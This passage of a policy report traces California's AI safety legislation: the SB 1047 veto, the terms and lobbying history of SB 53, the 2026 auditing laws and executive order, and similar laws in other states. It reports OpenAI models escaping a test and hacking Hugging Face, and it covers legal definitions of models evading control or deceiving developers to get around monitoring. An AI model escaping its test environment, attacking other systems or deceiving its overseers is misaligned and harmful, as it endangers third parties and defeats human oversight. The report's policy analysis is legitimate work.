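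Presidential ambition is the weakest of the rival explanations. Transformer asserted that Newsom thought it too risky to alienate powerful donors before a run for president, but offered no direct evidence of his reasoning. The theory is also hard to test because an ambitious governor had reasons both to veto the bill and to sign it. Donors might reward a veto, but polls suggested that voters liked safety testing. Transformer itself thought the veto might be a political miscalculation.

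Newsom had given a more believable reason two weeks before the veto. "I want to maintain our dominance. I want to maintain our innovation," he told a technology conference in San Francisco, though he added that he felt a responsibility to address the more extreme concerns. He also said, perhaps jokingly, that the outcome of a bill like this one depended on how persuasive the last caller was, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. That remark fits a governor who already worried about the industry and kept hearing from people who shared that worry.

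### Did signing SB 53 contradict the veto?

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which used the same compute threshold. Like SB 1047, it does not cover small, specialized models. If the danger of a false sense of security justified vetoing SB 1047, it should have counted heavily against SB 53 too.

Newsom's defenders can reasonably reply that SB 53 imposed lighter duties, mostly to publish safety plans and report incidents. A crude threshold matters less when the duties are light. A company that SB 53 covers by mistake has to do some extra paperwork, whereas SB 1047 could have stopped it from releasing its model. They can also point out that Newsom had asked for a law grounded in evidence and waited for his own expert group's work before he signed one.

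But the reply defends the veto by implying that SB 1047 required too much of the largest developers, whereas Newsom's main objection in his veto message was that the bill didn't cover other developers.

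## What became of SB 53 and the bills in other states?

SB 53 grew out of the work of Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, the academics Newsom had named in his veto message. They led an expert group that published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The group called its approach "trust but verify". Because AI companies know the most about their own models, it wanted them to disclose the risks they found and how they managed them, and it wanted outsiders to be able to check. As a warning, the group cited the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer. It also recommended incident reports and advised against relying on a single threshold to decide which models to regulate.

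The group endorsed no particular bill. But Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that the group's recommendations mostly mirrored the bill Newsom had just vetoed, except that it said little about legal liability.

Wiener introduced SB 53 early in 2025 with two of the less disputed parts of SB 1047, the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. The state Senate passed that version 37 to 0. On 9 July he added disclosure duties based on the group's report, a change he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Senate's final vote, on 13 September, was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

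### What the law requires

SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer", meaning a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Unlike SB 1047, it has no cost threshold, so it covers a lab that spent $90 million training a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which SB 1047 would not have covered. Only a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, has the full set of duties.

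The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill's September text, sets out these duties. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it uses, how it protects model weights and how it would respond to an incident. The state doesn't prescribe the safeguards, but the developer must follow its own framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any major change within 30 days.

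A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases a new frontier model. About every three months, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify what they removed.

These assessments concern "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

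Some duties apply to all frontier developers, whatever their revenue. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. They also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, although honest and reasonable mistakes don't violate this rule.

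The table compares the law with the final text of SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Training above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Training above 10^26 operations; full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |
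| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk remained | Not forbidden, but large developers must publish a risk summary |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
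| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Data centers | Had to identify their largest customers | No duties |
| Changes to the compute threshold | By a state agency | By the legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

SB 53's penalties are much smaller than SB 1047's but easier to impose. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer that breaks the disclosure or reporting rules, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. SB 53 doesn't require the harm, theft or imminent threat that SB 1047 did. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, so the bad publicity would probably hurt more.

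### What POLITICO reported about the lobbying

Several outlets cite POLITICO for details of how SB 53 reached its final form. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom’s Tech Ties with AI Bill* cites its reporting on a late amendment that lets companies with less than $500 million in revenue disclose only "high-level safety details". Gizmodo adds that legislators made the change partly at the technology industry's request.

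The committee's staff confirmed the amendment in their analysis, writing that legislators had raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and given companies below it a lighter report, as part of changes "to address opposition concerns". The lighter report covers the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Only the last two have much to do with safety, so the phrase "safety details" overstates what the report covers.

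The same changes helped the largest companies as well as smaller ones. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered.

According to Transformer, POLITICO reported in mid-August 2025 that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with ties to the Democrats over the previous year, including Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs. Transformer gives no other source for the hiring, and the number of lobbyists doesn't show what they achieved. Lehane's 11 August request to Newsom is better evidence of what OpenAI wanted. He asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice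 for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

OpenAI got part of this. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if it is at least as strict. The European code doesn't qualify. After Newsom signed the law, OpenAI praised it for creating "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", and Meta called it "a positive step". *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) credits POLITICO for these reactions and notes that neither company had openly championed the bill.

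Anthropic supported SB 53. Amodei told POLITICO that the bill required companies to disclose their plans and tests and to "tell the truth about them." His description matches the committee's account, which also lists Anthropic as a supporter. But he left out the duty to follow the published plans, which most clearly separates SB 53 from the voluntary promises companies had already made.

Several trade groups still objected. The Business Software Alliance (2025) formally opposed the bill in August, and Chamber of Progress asked Newsom to veto it. Andreessen Horowitz thought the law treated startups with more care than before but complained that it still regulated how companies develop AI.

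### Did the changes weaken SB 53 too much?

The main criticism of SB 53 is that it relies on trusting companies, with most of the verification dropped. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state had no systematic way to check whether companies kept their commitments and would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quoted Newsom's own assessment that the bill "does a little, not enough".

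This makes the narrower whistleblower rules more important. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the late amendments for limiting who qualifies. "Illusion" overstates the problem, because an older California law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, including a violation of SB 53. But if a danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects a safety researcher who reports it and not a colleague in another department. It doesn't protect contractors either, although an earlier version of the bill analyzed by the California State Assembly did.

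The bill's defenders thought a narrow law aimed at the right companies was worth having. Encode's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025) argued that the largest developers might pose the highest risks because they have the most advanced systems and build them into services used by millions of young people. Transformer suggested that published safety policies could help later lawsuits by giving courts a record of what careful companies do. If so, SB 53 might restore a little of the liability that the expert group had avoided.

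Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had criticized SB 1047, doubted that disclosures about biological risks would make the average American trust AI companies more. He still thought the bill could be worth passing.

Another defense is that legislators didn't yet know enough to write stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in bad policy and one that waits may leave people exposed. According to the guide, SB 53 addresses this by making companies produce evidence that lawmakers can use in later laws. That is a good reason to start with disclosure, but the approach only works if the state learns of serious incidents.

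### Why SB 53 missed OpenAI's security incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was close to the kind of event Wiener had warned about. But the state said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The law's definitions make that result unsurprising. Loss of control over a model, theft of its weights and tampering with them are critical safety incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which for property means more than $1 billion of damage. A hack that injures nobody and does far less damage than that doesn't meet any of these definitions.

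The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. Nobody has to be hurt, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. A model that breaks out of a test designed for another purpose could qualify, so this category was the most likely to lead to a mandatory report.

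Wiener's July 2025 version of SB 53 would probably have covered the hack. His announcement gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report. In September, legislators limited some types of incident to those that "actually result in harm", in the committee staff's words. SB 1047 might also have covered the hack, because its reporting rule included a model acting without a user's request, even if nobody was injured. But OpenAI could have disputed whether the hack raised the risk of critical harm. Wiener told Mission Local that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake.

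A reporting rule would have required the companies to give the state an account of the hack within a fixed time, instead of letting them choose what to tell it, though it would not have prevented the hack.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, called it a law the company had opposed. This slightly oversimplifies OpenAI's position, since in 2025 the company objected to California's general approach without naming the bill. Still, the request was a change for OpenAI, which had asked for exemptions from state rules a year earlier.

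### California's new measures in 2026

On 9 September, Newsom signed two AI auditing laws. SB 813 creates a system for approving independent organizations that assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 regulates auditors who check whether companies comply with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must open a register of these auditors by 1 January 2029, and that only registered auditors may carry out such audits from then on. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance opposed them because it feared that California's rules would conflict with national and international standards still in development.

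The two laws provide for qualified checkers, but they don't seem to require AI labs to use them. Nine days later, Newsom was still asking for advice on whether to require that. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) referred to AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and to apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI. It directed the Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria for the safety organizations by May 2027 and to speed up its work on auditors.

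Newsom also wanted recommendations by 16 November on four possible changes to the law:

- placing independent inspectors inside the largest labs;
- having outsiders verify the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover recent losses of control.

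*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) noted that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, including the kill switch. The order also reopened the questions of whether to require outside checks, which legislators had removed from SB 53, and whether to require reports of incidents that hurt nobody.

The agency's recommendations went further than the order. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced them on 18 November. The state, rather than each company, would set minimum safety standards, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and use. In an emergency, the state could order a company to shut down a model. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

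The proposed minimum standards are consistent with Newsom's veto, since they would apply to all AI companies and not only the largest. The shutdown power is harder to reconcile with the veto, because it would be stronger than anything in SB 1047, which gave no state agency a general power to order a shutdown. Newsom can reasonably answer that the danger was more speculative in 2024. None of these proposals is law yet, and his term ends in January 2027, so the new legislature and the next governor will decide what happens to them.

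Ziosi and colleagues found similar gaps in SB 53. They wrote that California needs more capacity to evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement. They also thought early decisions about how detailed the companies' frameworks must be, and which incidents to prioritize, would shape the law for years. Cuéllar, who had helped lead Newsom's expert group, was one of the writers and has since joined Anthropic. Their criticisms are more convincing because they were not hostile to the law.

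### New York, Illinois and the federal government

Other states adopted the same basic design. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after requiring changes to the version legislators had passed. Earlier that autumn, Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, had compared SB 53 unfavorably with New York's bill and blamed industry lobbying for weakening California's. But Winshell was comparing SB 53 with the bill as it stood before Hochul's changes, so the comparison doesn't show that New York's final law is stronger.

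By October 2026, Illinois had joined California and New York as the only states with frontier AI laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. All three laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring the other two. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies also points to bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and sees an emerging consensus around requiring companies to write and publish safety frameworks.

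The states acted despite opposition from Washington. In 2025 President Trump's allies tried to use a provision in his main budget bill to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, shortly before Wiener expanded SB 53. In December Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't repeal a state law by itself, and SB 53 took effect in 2026 as planned.

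Preemption by Congress would be a more serious threat. When Newsom signed SB 53, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs said recent talks in Congress about a federal standard were encouraging. SB 53 would be a tempting model for one, since large AI companies already comply with it. But if Congress copied its terms and barred states from going further, only Congress could close the gap the OpenAI incident exposed. It had passed no AI safety law when Newsom issued his order in September 2026.
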